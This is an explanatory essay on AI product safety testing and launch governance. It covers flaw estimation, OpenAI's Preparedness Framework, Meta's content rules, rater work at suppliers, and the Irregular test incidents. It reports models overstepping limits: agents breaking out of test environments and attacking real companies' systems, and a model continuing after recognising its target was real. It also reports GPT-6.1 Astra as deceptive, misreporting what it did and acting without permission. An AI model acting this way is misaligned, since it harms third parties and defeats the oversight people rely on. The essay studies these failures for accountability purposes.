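Outside testers can show that a released product has a flaw, but usually not whether the company missed it or knew about it and launched anyway. Tom Siegel, who directs the Youth AI Safety Institute, told Indiana Public Media (*ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk*, 2026) that OpenAI had launched the teen product hastily and without thorough testing. His team tested the product but could not see OpenAI's internal tests. Some of the behaviour the team criticised was deliberate, such as a "Show me the answer" button in the tutoring mode, which OpenAI defends as giving students a choice. OpenAI also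 knew before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in August that the model did worse than its predecessor on simulated conversations about self-harm.

The share of flaws that escape testing is:

share that escapes = flaws in released products / (flaws fixed before release + flaws in released products)

Companies don't publish a full count of the flaws they fix before release. The number of flaws left in released products is also unknown, because outside testers find only some of them and choose scenarios where they expect trouble.

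The method ecologists use to count fish in a lake could help estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in a product, another finds 15, and 5 appear on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the flaws the first team found. If it also found a quarter of all the flaws, the product has about 60. The teams have found 30 different flaws between them, so about 30 remain undiscovered.

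The estimate works only if the teams search independently, test the same version and count flaws in the same way. If both teams look in the obvious places, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. They must also agree on whether missing hotlines in replies about depression and mania count as one flaw or two. The existing tests don't meet these conditions, since the GAO and Common Sense Media looked for different harms in different versions. Common Sense Media has asked OpenAI to give independent researchers access before release and to share the results of its internal safety assessments. Those results could help supply the other missing number, which is how many flaws OpenAI caught in time.

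## Who inside the company decides whether a product ships?

Suppose that three days before the homework helper's update is due out, a safety evaluator at the developer finds a dozen long conversations in which the new model agrees too readily with the user. The product manager has a launch date to meet, and the executive above him has seen a good A/B test result. There may be no written rule requiring either of them to wait.

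### What each role knows, can stop and gains

The table describes a typical large developer. Titles vary, and companies rarely publish how they judge or pay these staff, so the last column is inferred from each job's purpose.

| Role | What they know | What they can stop | What they are probably rewarded for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training engineers | Which data and reward signals changed | Their own change, before it joins the combined model | Better scores and finished models |
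| Authors of behaviour rules | What the model should do, and which cases were hard to settle | A type of answer, by forbidding it, but rarely a launch | Rules that other teams can apply |
| Safety evaluators | The scores, and how much each test could have missed | A launch, if their test is blocking | Complete results, on time |
| Red team | Which attacks work | Usually nothing directly | Finding failures |
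| Product manager | What users want and what competitors are doing | A feature, or the date | Growth and punctual launches |
| Legal and policy staff | Laws, complaints and lawsuits | Little directly, though executives seldom ignore a warning that a launch is illegal | Keeping the company out of court and out of the news |
| Executive | Summaries from everyone else | Any launch | The company's growth and reputation |
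| Board committee | What executives report, and whatever it thinks to ask for | A launch, if it has power to reverse the executive | Avoiding a scandal |

The people who know most about a flaw usually have the least control over the launch date. The evaluator has read the transcripts, but the executive may see her finding only as one amber square on a slide with thirty green ones. A very small firm has a different problem. The homework company might have six employees, and its founder might do half the jobs in the table. She would hear about every flaw and could stop any launch, but she also needs sales before the school year starts.

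The people who write the rules have more influence than the table suggests, because everyone who later tests the product tests it against those rules. One example is OpenAI's Model Spec. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company reorganised it in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and care, and acknowledged that its models do not yet fully follow it. Evaluators who test a release candidate against the new text will therefore find failures every time, and someone has to decide which of them justify a delay. Separate platform safety teams at OpenAI write the usage policies and monitor the live product. According to OpenAI (2025), these teams pass what they learn to the people working on safety earlier in development.

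There is some evidence about what OpenAI rewards, mostly from its critics. California's attorney general sued the company in November 2026, alleging an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety," according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is a claim in a lawsuit, but OpenAI's 2025 target of 5% more daily users also suggests that it prioritizes growth.

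Staff also notice what happens to colleagues who object. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired a top safety executive after she opposed a planned release of erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Outsiders can't tell who is right, and most of her former colleagues probably can't either. Some of them may now hesitate to oppose a launch.

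### Who has the final say at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most severe risks, staff test a model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group can recommend the launch, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones. Its recommendation goes to the chief executive or someone he designates, who makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it.

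The advisory group has limited power. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and can make decisions without it. The framework states that the group has no power to "filibuster" and should keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks.

A rule that lets the chief executive act without waiting for a committee is sensible in an emergency, including one that calls for pulling a product. But the same rule means that nobody below the chief executive can hold a launch against his wishes. The board can, though it depends heavily on executives for information. It could help that employees have a modest right to ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and to report suspected breaches of the policy.

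These arrangements have been changing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising the framework. A day earlier, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding it, but both accounts describe separate senior staff handling areas such as biological risk and cybersecurity. OpenAI added that they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin worries that no single team now sees all the risks together. Jain presumably does, but she has much less time than a team would.

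In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that decisions about moving a model from one stage to the next "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee. The word "may" leaves open which launches get this review and oversight.

### Rules written for catastrophes

The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI closely tracks a risk only if it meets five conditions. The route to the harm must be plausible, the capability behind it must be measurable, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

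The case of the boy who wants to stop his antidepressants meets some of these conditions. The route to harm is easy to describe, testers can measure how often the model approves of his plan, and a death can't be undone. But the case doesn't involve thousands of deaths or a new kind of threat, since people could get bad advice about medication long before 2021. Even if the evaluator brought a hundred transcripts instead of a dozen, the framework would not require the advisory group to look at them.

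OpenAI says that it set a high threshold so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that other parts of its safety work deal with lesser harms. This is reasonable up to a point, because a committee that reviewed every bad answer would have little time left for risks such as biological weapons. As a result, however, OpenAI has documented its decision process in most detail for disasters that have not happened, and its process for harms that occur every week is much harder to find.

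A newer OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, lowers the threshold. It explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, and it counts risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The "single incident" condition matters for consumer products because if an assistant contributed to 200 suicides in a year, each in a different household, no incident would involve more than one death. OpenAI could choose to count such a pattern, since the definition isn't a closed list, but it does not have to.

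One of the document's four risk categories is harmful manipulation. Its examples are influence operations and election interference, not a chatbot that flatters people into bad decisions. OpenAI calls its approach to this category exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before it. The document assigns legal responsibility to OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the European Union. Both are companies, so an employee with a worrying transcript would still have to find out which person to send it to.

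Other developers' frameworks have a similar scope. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left the final decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy but kept its focus on catastrophic risks. Google's Frontier Safety Framework requires approval from an internal governance body once a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities. Meta's Frontier AI Framework concentrates on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. None of these three frameworks was written to decide whether a chatbot is safe for vulnerable users such as depressed teenagers.

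For that kind of harm, the decision is part of the ordinary launch process. At OpenAI, that process includes safety evaluations that can block a launch and a May 2025 promise to let problems with personality or reliability stop a release. Both can work, but the company has not tied them to a named committee with written powers, the way it has for bioweapons.

### Two products that testing stopped

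On 6 June 2025 Meta's red team reported that an AI product had failed 66.8% of its tests for child sexual exploitation, 63.6% for a category that combined sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate, and 54.8% for suicide and self-harm. The figures became public during New Mexico's child-safety trial against Meta.

Meta and Damon McCoy, a computer scientist who testified for the state, disagree about what the figures describe. Meta says it decided not to launch the product because of what the red team found, and that the purpose of testing is to find such problems. McCoy presented the report as evidence about Meta's chatbots in general, and told the court that they broke the company's own content rules almost two-thirds of the time. Meta already had chatbots on the market at that point, and teenagers were using them. Both accounts could be partly true if the tested product shared a model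 or safeguards with those chatbots. Settling the matter would require knowing exactly which version the red team attacked and what Meta released to the public afterwards.

Either way, the rates come from deliberate attacks, and rates in ordinary use can be hundreds of times lower. If Meta's account is right, this is still a clear case of testing keeping a harmful consumer product away from users. But the decision was easy, because a two-thirds failure rate on child sexual exploitation is obviously too high. The case doesn't show what Meta would have done about a rate of 3% with a launch date approaching.

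OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, the month before its planned release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the earlier model in two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report did not identify.

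The model had also become more persistent. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model sometimes continued without asking the user's permission and turned to outside tools even when that could be unsafe. OpenAI plans to look for the cause and keep refining the model.

A month earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol despite its worse score on self-harm. Reassuring live experiments with Sol may explain the different outcome, but the circumstances also differed. By late September, OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, the company had paused some of its training, and another agent exceeding its permissions would have been very damaging. OpenAI also already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, so it was giving up an upgrade rather than its only flagship. It might have decided differently under less scrutiny.

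### A rulebook that allowed the harm

Safety testing can fail if the rules for acceptable behaviour are wrong. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters report, explains that the document told staff and contractors which chatbot behaviour to treat as acceptable when they built and trained Meta's products. The document allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

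According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said such conversations should never have been allowed. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently.

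If the passages contradicted Meta's policies, it's odd that nobody in three departments noticed. Each department may have read only for its own concerns. A lawyer might check whether an example was illegal, and an engineer whether raters could apply it consistently, while both assumed that someone else had asked whether it was decent. People may also approve a document of that length without reading every example. A less charitable explanation is that some of them read these examples and thought them acceptable. Meta's statement doesn't settle which explanation is correct.

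A month later, Senator Edward Markey wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how examples got into the document, who approved each one, and whether the red team used it (Markey, 2025). The last question matters most for testing, because testers who judge replies by a rulebook that permits romantic talk with a child will pass a romantic reply to a twelve-year-old. Human raters and automated graders instructed to use the rulebook would pass it too, so one bad line can cause several checks that look independent to miss the same flaw. The red team's 66.8% could even be an underestimate if the team was applying the same standards in June.

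Markey also pointed out that the document contained repeated examples involving children, although Meta purportedly barred children from its platforms. Whoever wrote it had evidently thought about children as users. This makes the failure harder to excuse than the usual one, in which a company doesn't consider a group at all.

Some of this would take little effort to prevent. A company could ask someone outside the drafting team, such as a paediatric nurse, to read fifty random examples and mark any that seem wrong. It could also publish the rules, as OpenAI does with its Model Spec, so that outsiders can check them. Meta declined to give Reuters the revised version of its rules.

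### Warnings from staff

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives because they were worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the company added no new security measures. The New York Times reported this in September 2026, based on messages its reporters had seen and interviews with the employees. DT Next carries the full article under the title *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

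OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but conceded "a need to move faster" on security. The newspaper discloses in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, but OpenAI's own account is similar on the main point. In August the company published a technical report on the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report's finding that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments.

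Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. A company with thousands of engineers must receive a lot of worried emails, and most of them won't precede a disaster. The reported reply stands out in this case because it was about the schedule, which left the employees nothing to discuss except how much the schedule mattered. If an executive had written back explaining why the monitoring was adequate, the explanation might have been wrong, but the employees could have argued with the reasons.

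The report also shows that formal and practical authority can differ. Employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. Yet the Preparedness Framework gives the chief executive or his delegate the final decision on launches. Whoever makes that decision needs to know whether the tests behind a launch were sound.

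In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the catastrophic-risk tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet its May launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Someone familiar with the testing told the newspaper that the team had completed the tests, but that this was not the best way to work.

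Both descriptions may be accurate. Automated tests run quickly, so a week may be enough to produce every required score, but it isn't enough to deal with a bad one. If a worrying result appears on the fifth day, staff have two days to check that it's real, find a fix, retrain the model, and test it again. In practice they will either miss the launch date or explain the result away, and a test that was supposed to block the launch is merely recorded. These tests concerned catastrophic risks, but the same pressure applies to the evaluator with her dozen transcripts and three days.

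### One owner, many signatures or an independent veto

Companies could respond to these failures by making one named person answerable for each launch. That person would have a reason to ask for the transcripts behind the score, and employees would know whom to warn. OpenAI already does this for the most serious risks, with the chief executive or his delegate as the owner. But the chief executive also answers for revenue, and he has too many decisions to make to read forty-message conversations about antidepressants, so ownership at that level tends to mean approving a summary. An owner for each product would know the evidence better, but would probably also be under more pressure to meet the launch target.

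Shared sign-off brings in more kinds of knowledge, but it can also make each reviewer less careful. If five reviewers work separately and each has a 30% chance of noticing a flaw, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If each reviewer skims, trusting the other four to be careful, and the individual chance falls to 5%, the group's chance is about 23%, which is lower than that of one careful reviewer. These numbers are invented, but Meta's content standards look like the second case. A partial remedy is to have each reviewer sign a specific claim. The evaluator, for example, would sign a statement that her tests could have detected excessive agreement in long conversations, which she couldn't honestly do if she had tested only opening messages.

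An independent veto would let someone with no stake in a launch stop it. Critics usually object that this person would be too cautious, because they would take the blame for a harmful launch but get no credit for a good one. Delays can also harm users. GPT-5 handled mental health conversations better than GPT-4o, so vetoing it over a lesser flaw would have kept people on the worse model for longer.

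A veto also requires access, and outsiders don't yet have much. In November 2026 OpenAI announced "embedded assessors" from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study or test AI models. ITPro reports that they will receive some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code and unfinished versions of models. They will assess and publish mainly on whether models covertly work against their developers and whether monitoring would detect this. The listed subjects do not include teenagers' conversations.

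Critics think the access is too narrow even for that. Altman promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved in advance. The two employees who emailed executives about monitoring could not have raised their concerns privately with such an assessor. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

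Another approach is to change what happens when nobody objects. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue training their most advanced models. Ideally this would be a safety case, a written argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, and its proposal concerns training. Applied to a consumer launch, it would require the product's owner to explain why an update is safe for a tired teenager after forty messages, instead of requiring the evaluator to prove within three days that it's dangerous. If the owner couldn't provide that explanation, that would be a reason to wait.

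These arrangements can be combined. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, divides responsibility for large-scale risks into oversight, ownership, support and assurance. METR cautions that the template is not a recommendation or the state of the art, but the same division could apply to smaller harms. For the homework helper's model, a board committee could oversee launches, one executive could own the decision, and the evaluators could support it with evidence. Someone outside the product team would provide assurance by checking that the others had done their parts.

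Of the three arrangements, a full veto seems the hardest to justify for everyday harms, because it could keep safer models from shipping. A short delay, like the one an uneasy tester might call, would provide most of the benefit. The person responsible for assurance could also call one, and an owner who overruled her would have to send the reasons to the board committee. In the cases at OpenAI, staff raised doubts and executives went ahead, apparently without having to explain their reasons to a board committee. A delay would not have helped with Meta's rulebook unless the person calling it had read the examples. The evidence for any of this is a handful of cases, most of which became public because something went wrong.

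## What do contractors do, and what are they answerable for?

The evaluator with three days to stop the homework helper's update works for its developer, but many of the people who read a model's answers before launch work for another firm. Suppose one of them, a former school nurse, reads the reply that calls the boy's decision mature and thinks the reply could put him in hospital. Her task is to click on the better of two replies. Her supervisor works for a supplier rather than the developer, and she has never met anyone who approves launches.

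Contractors do three different jobs. Raters write example answers and score, compare or correct a model's replies. Suppliers recruit raters or red teamers, train them, check their work and deliver the results. Security evaluators build whole test environments and assess whether a model could, for example, carry out a cyberattack.

Google buys ratings from GlobalLogic, a services firm owned by Hitachi. GlobalLogic's raters, many with advanced degrees, edit, rewrite and test replies from products such as the Gemini chatbot, according to HR Grapevine's *Google AI contractors fired amid work conditions dispute* (2025). GlobalLogic had long supplied "generalist raters" for Google Search and added "super raters" for AI products in 2023, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. Google doesn't publish how many people do this work,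 but someone who works with the raters told The Nation (2025) that there might be as many as 12,000, spread over seven to ten contractors.

### From the guidelines to the rater and back

To set up a rating task, the company turns its rules, such as Meta's content standards, into instructions and sends them to the supplier with a batch of conversations. The supplier divides the batch into small tasks and assigns each one to several raters.

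The nurse's screen shows the boy's last message and two replies. Reply A praises his decision and offers a revision timetable. Reply B tells him to speak to his doctor before stopping and suggests that he sleep first. Her instructions are to pick the more helpful and supportive reply. The screen doesn't show the product's name, the users' ages or the launch date. The company may have decent reasons for leaving these out, since it wants to keep unreleased products secret and doesn't want raters to favour the new version. But she has to guess from the words "my essay" that the user is a schoolboy.

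Her choice then becomes a small piece of data. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, describe how this works when a rater ranks four replies. A ranking such as A first, C second, and B and D tied for last breaks down into five preferences between pairs, plus one tie. Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, a program that scores new replies by predicting which ones people would prefer. Reward models commonly use this formula:

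chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If four of five raters choose Reply A and only the nurse chooses Reply B, the formula fits their votes best when A scores about 1.39 points higher than B. Her vote narrows the gap, but training will still make replies like A more likely. The data also don't record that she thought A was dangerous, so her vote looks the same as that of someone who disliked A's punctuation.

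Adding raters can make this worse. Suppose one rater in five would recognise the danger. The chance that a majority recognises it is about 10% with three raters and 6% with five. Yet the chance that at least one of the five recognises it is 67%, so the supplier will usually have the warning and then discard it when it counts the votes.

A company could instead give raters a separate button for "this could injure someone" and send a reply to a specialist if even one rater clicks it. This would produce false alarms. If each rater wrongly clicks on 3% of harmless replies, five raters reading the same replies will send about 14% of them for review. For 1,000 harmless replies, that is roughly 140 reviews, or seven hours' work for a clinician who spends three minutes on each. That seems practical for a set of conversations about medication, but not for every rating a large company buys.

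### What different raters notice

The 67% figure holds only if the five raters judge independently. If they share a background and a blind spot, the chance that anyone notices could be closer to a single rater's 20%. A supplier that wants to catch more kinds of harm therefore needs raters who differ, and a way to keep their differences in the results.

Spelda and Stritecky cite evidence that the preferences used to train reward models represent only some social groups, and that the resulting models can further marginalise underrepresented communities. They find no satisfactory account of how developers of commercial models handle raters who rank the same replies differently, apart from some experiments with more democratic methods. Collecting a wide range of views carefully is slow and expensive. They think this is why developers ask chatbot customers for ratings, and developers often save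 more money by having another model do the ranking. The paper is mainly a critical argument, so it doesn't measure how many harmful answers a more varied group of raters would have caught.

A company can also reduce disagreement by choosing who rates. Elon Musk's company xAI calls its raters tutors. In its guidelines for the chatbot Grok, it expected them to "spot bias" in answers on political subjects, according to Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke*. Four workers felt that the training heavily favoured right-wing beliefs, and one thought xAI prepared tutors in a way designed to filter out people with left-leaning views. xAI did not respond to requests for comment. Four people's impressions can't establish that xAI filtered anyone out. But if a company did select raters this way, their ratings would agree more closely, and a manager could easily mistake that agreement for accuracy.

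Using experts doesn't remove the problem, because they also disagree, as OpenAI's clinicians did. A specialist's lone objection may be one side of a real dispute, and the team should record it as one. A supplier that scores raters by how often they match the majority will mark the nurse down for the most important rating.

Specialists probably help most when they set the standard, as the psychiatrists did when they decided which of Common Sense Media's prompts called for a crisis resource. A larger, mixed group can then look for failures, since a seventeen-year-old and a night-shift worker will type things that a psychiatrist wouldn't. Majumdar and colleagues' complaint about the narrow knowledge of red teams also supports using a mixed group. The number of additional flaws this group finds depends on the product and the harm. A company could measure it cheaply by giving the mixed group and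 a team of specialists the same release candidate for a week and comparing their lists.

### Five minutes for a conversation

The nurse also needs time to read. Particle News, summarising an investigation by the magazine WIRED, lists strict task timers of about five minutes among the GlobalLogic workers' complaints. That may be enough time to compare two short answers about algebra, but not to review a long conversation. If the boy and the homework helper have had forty exchanges of about 180 words each, the transcript has 7,200 words and takes half an hour to read at an ordinary speed. In five minutes the nurse could read only the last six or seven exchanges, with no time left to compare the replies, and she might never see that the boy hadn't slept.

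Complaints about speed go back to when Google's chatbot was called Bard. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* relays a Bloomberg report that raters at two other suppliers reviewed Bard's answers at great speed for as little as $14 an hour. At GlobalLogic, direct hires earned roughly $28 to $32 an hour and agency workers $18 to $22, according to Particle News. These reports rest on workers' accounts and don't compare hurried ratings with unhurried ones, so the effect on quality is an inference, though a fairly safe one for long transcripts that raters don't have time to read.

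Job security affects whether raters speak up. More than 200 contractors on Google's AI products say they lost their jobs without warning in August 2025, and HR Grapevine reports that they allege this was part of an effort to silence protests over pay and conditions. At least two former workers filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board, the American agency that protects workers' right to organise. Fortune (2025) covered an earlier complaint in which task lead Ricardo Levario alleged that GlobalLogic fired him for raising pay issues, and that his dismissal "resulted in a chill" on his colleagues' willingness to use their rights.

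According to Particle News, Google replied that it did not employ these workers and that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for their jobs and conditions. GlobalLogic had not given a detailed public response and declined to comment to The Nation. The Alphabet Workers Union, which represents some staff at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and at its suppliers, argues that Alphabet should make sure suppliers respect workers' legal rights.

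Google may be right about who employs the raters, but that doesn't settle who is answerable for the quality of their ratings. A company that buys ratings done in five minutes each is relying on people who haven't read the long conversations they rate, whoever set the time limit. The disputes were about pay and organising, and none of these reports describes GlobalLogic firing someone for reporting a harmful answer. Still, a rater who has just seen 200 colleagues lose their jobs will probably hesitate to tell a supervisor that the instructions are dangerous.

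The material can be distressing. Twelve current and former xAI workers said they regularly came across sexually explicit material, including AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to Futurism's *Grok's Populi*. The original report, by Business Insider, quotes Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford University, who said a company that draws no hard line at unpleasant content faces "more gray areas". Grey areas also make a rater's job harder, because raters have to use their judgement instead of following a rule.

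xAI asked some employees to sign a waiver accepting that such content might traumatise them, and ignored staff warnings about the consequences of weaker safeguards, according to allegations that The Independent relays from The Washington Post. A waiver may help the company if an employee sues, but it does nothing to get a worrying example to the people who set the safeguards. These were employees, too, so hiring everyone directly would not be enough to make a company listen.

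When a company changes its guidelines, it may not notice that older ratings are out of date. When Meta removed the passages that allowed romantic talk with children, any ratings that contractors had made under the old text would have stayed in its data unless someone found and redid them. A company can find those ratings only if it recorded which version of the guidelines applied to each one.

### How Irregular's tests reached real companies

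Irregular, based in Tel Aviv, tests whether new models could carry out cyberattacks. It falls between a contractor and an independent tester, because it designs its own scenarios but the AI companies pay it and decide some of the conditions. In spring 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during its tests.

In the tests, a model tries to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that its prompt told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet. In one scenario, the fictional company had the same name as a real website, and when Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, it attacked the real website.

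Anthropic found the incidents only after OpenAI disclosed a separate break-in, at Hugging Face. It began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and stopped its cyber evaluations the same day. It found the fault in a day, and identified six runs that had affected three organisations. On 27 July it told Irregular and began contacting the organisations. The two it could reach had not noticed the incidents. The earliest incident dated from April, so the fault had gone undetected for about three months.

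Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta attributed it to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". OpenAI also blamed the test environment. Google confirmed on 18 September, after a report in The Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google said Gemini had stopped itself each time before doing further damage, and that no announcement was needed because its safety checks had worked as intended. In a statement reported in TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*, Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said that Google had told the three companies and that its partner had since changed its testing processes.

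Irregular says all the disclosures trace back to one fault. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, concludes that the incidents were mostly a failure to manage a supplier rather than four laboratories losing control of four models. That explains how the models got onto the internet, but not everything they did there. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 identified its target as real and carried on, while a newer internal model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. That difference comes from the models, which Irregular didn't train.

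### Who owed which check

In November 2026, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed the incidents on human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that its customers typically get results within 48 to 72 hours, after thousands of simulations. Each side had checks it could have made. The table uses Anthropic's case because it is the best documented.

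| Check | Irregular's part | Anthropic's part |
|---|---|---|
| Is the fictional company's name unused? | It chose the name, and its background check missed the real website | It could reasonably rely on Irregular |
| Is the internet really switched off? | It ran the environment and left the connection open | Its prompt said there was no access, and it could have tested that first |
| Does the model know what it may attack? | It gave the model the addresses of the simulated target | Its prompt set no limit on where to search |
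| Which safeguards may be off? | It needed to know, so that it could contain the model | It chose to run the models without the usual filters and monitoring |
| Is anyone watching the runs? | It could have reviewed logs and transcripts | So could Anthropic |

Anthropic acknowledges most of its share of the responsibility. It wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a sensible way for both firms to work, since checking an internet connection twice takes little effort. It also noted that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. Leaving them off is normal in tests of what a model can do, but it gives the company more reason to check that the test environment is isolated.

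Meta said in its statement that its partner had made a mistake. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) responded with a letter asking about Meta's own containment and live monitoring, and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards. These are better questions than who made this mistake, because Meta will hire other suppliers and some of them will also make mistakes.

Irregular argues that the incidents were hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and its logs are full of simulated attacks that ordinary security software would flag. Someone who read 100 random transcripts would have had at most about a 1% chance of finding one. But an alarm for any traffic leaving the test network would go off whether or not an attack looked suspicious. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*,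 Justin Elze of the security firm TrustedSec said that monitoring seemed like something to solve "before offering your testing services".

Computer scientist Alan Woodward, the other main critic in The Record, objects that Irregular's postmortem gives three different explanations for the clash of names: an oversight, a website too obscure to find, and the chance that new websites appear after a test is designed. One of Irregular's planned fixes, checking names again before each run, would directly address only the last. Woodward also points out that the postmortem gives no dates, doesn't name who is responsible for the fixes, and offers outsiders no way to check them. A fuller account was possible, since Britain's AI Security Institute had reported on incidents in its own tests earlier that month and included the number of incidents, the models involved and the times of detection.

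Irregular was quicker to tell its customers than the public. It says it informed the affected companies in late July, within days of hearing from Anthropic. But *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that on 7 August the company declined to say whether any other clients were affected. Irregular later wrote that it had timed its postmortem to follow public comments from all relevant customers, a practice that lets a supplier's slowest client delay disclosure. When The Record covered the incidents, only three customers had commented, and Google's confirmation came weeks later.

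A mistake like Irregular's is easier to miss in a consumer test. Suppose a supplier tests the homework helper's protections for teenagers but accidentally creates all the accounts with adult birth dates. No outside company gets hacked, and nothing alerts anyone to the mistake. The supplier reports no problems, but it has tested a version of the product that no teenager will use.

### What a contractor can fairly answer for

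A contractor controls the work it agreed to do, so it can fairly be held responsible for doing that work and for stating clearly what it left out. A red team that tried only English prompts should report that, but it should not have to answer for failures in Spanish if the company ordered a test in English.

A contractor can also answer for competence, which means different things at different levels. A rater owes honest attention within the time she has. A supplier owes suitable people, workable instructions and enough time for the task, and should refuse a job whose terms don't allow this. A security evaluator owes adequate staffing and a test environment that works as described. In October 2026, agents being tested by the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs tried to break into the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Trajectory acknowledged in its own report a gap in oversight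 while a manager was on medical leave, according to *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026). Epoch responded by proposing three minimum standards for evaluators: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards.

A contractor's remaining duty is to report problems promptly, and the industry's record on this is poor. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* cites a count by the security vendor Manifold Security of 59 publicly reported incidents in which AI agents took harmful actions their operators hadn't intended. The median time from the first action to public disclosure was 70 days, and fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the cause. The median includes time before anyone noticed the incident, so it overstates how long companies waited to disclose what they knew. A contractor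 controls how soon it tells the client after noticing a problem, so it can be held responsible for that delay.

Only the company can decide which harms to test for, which version to supply, how much the contractor may know about the product and its users, and whether to launch after a bad report. It answers for those decisions and for the instructions it wrote. Whether the contractor must also pay damages is a separate legal question, and the contract between them can't decide what either owes an injured user.

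### Getting a warning to the launch decision

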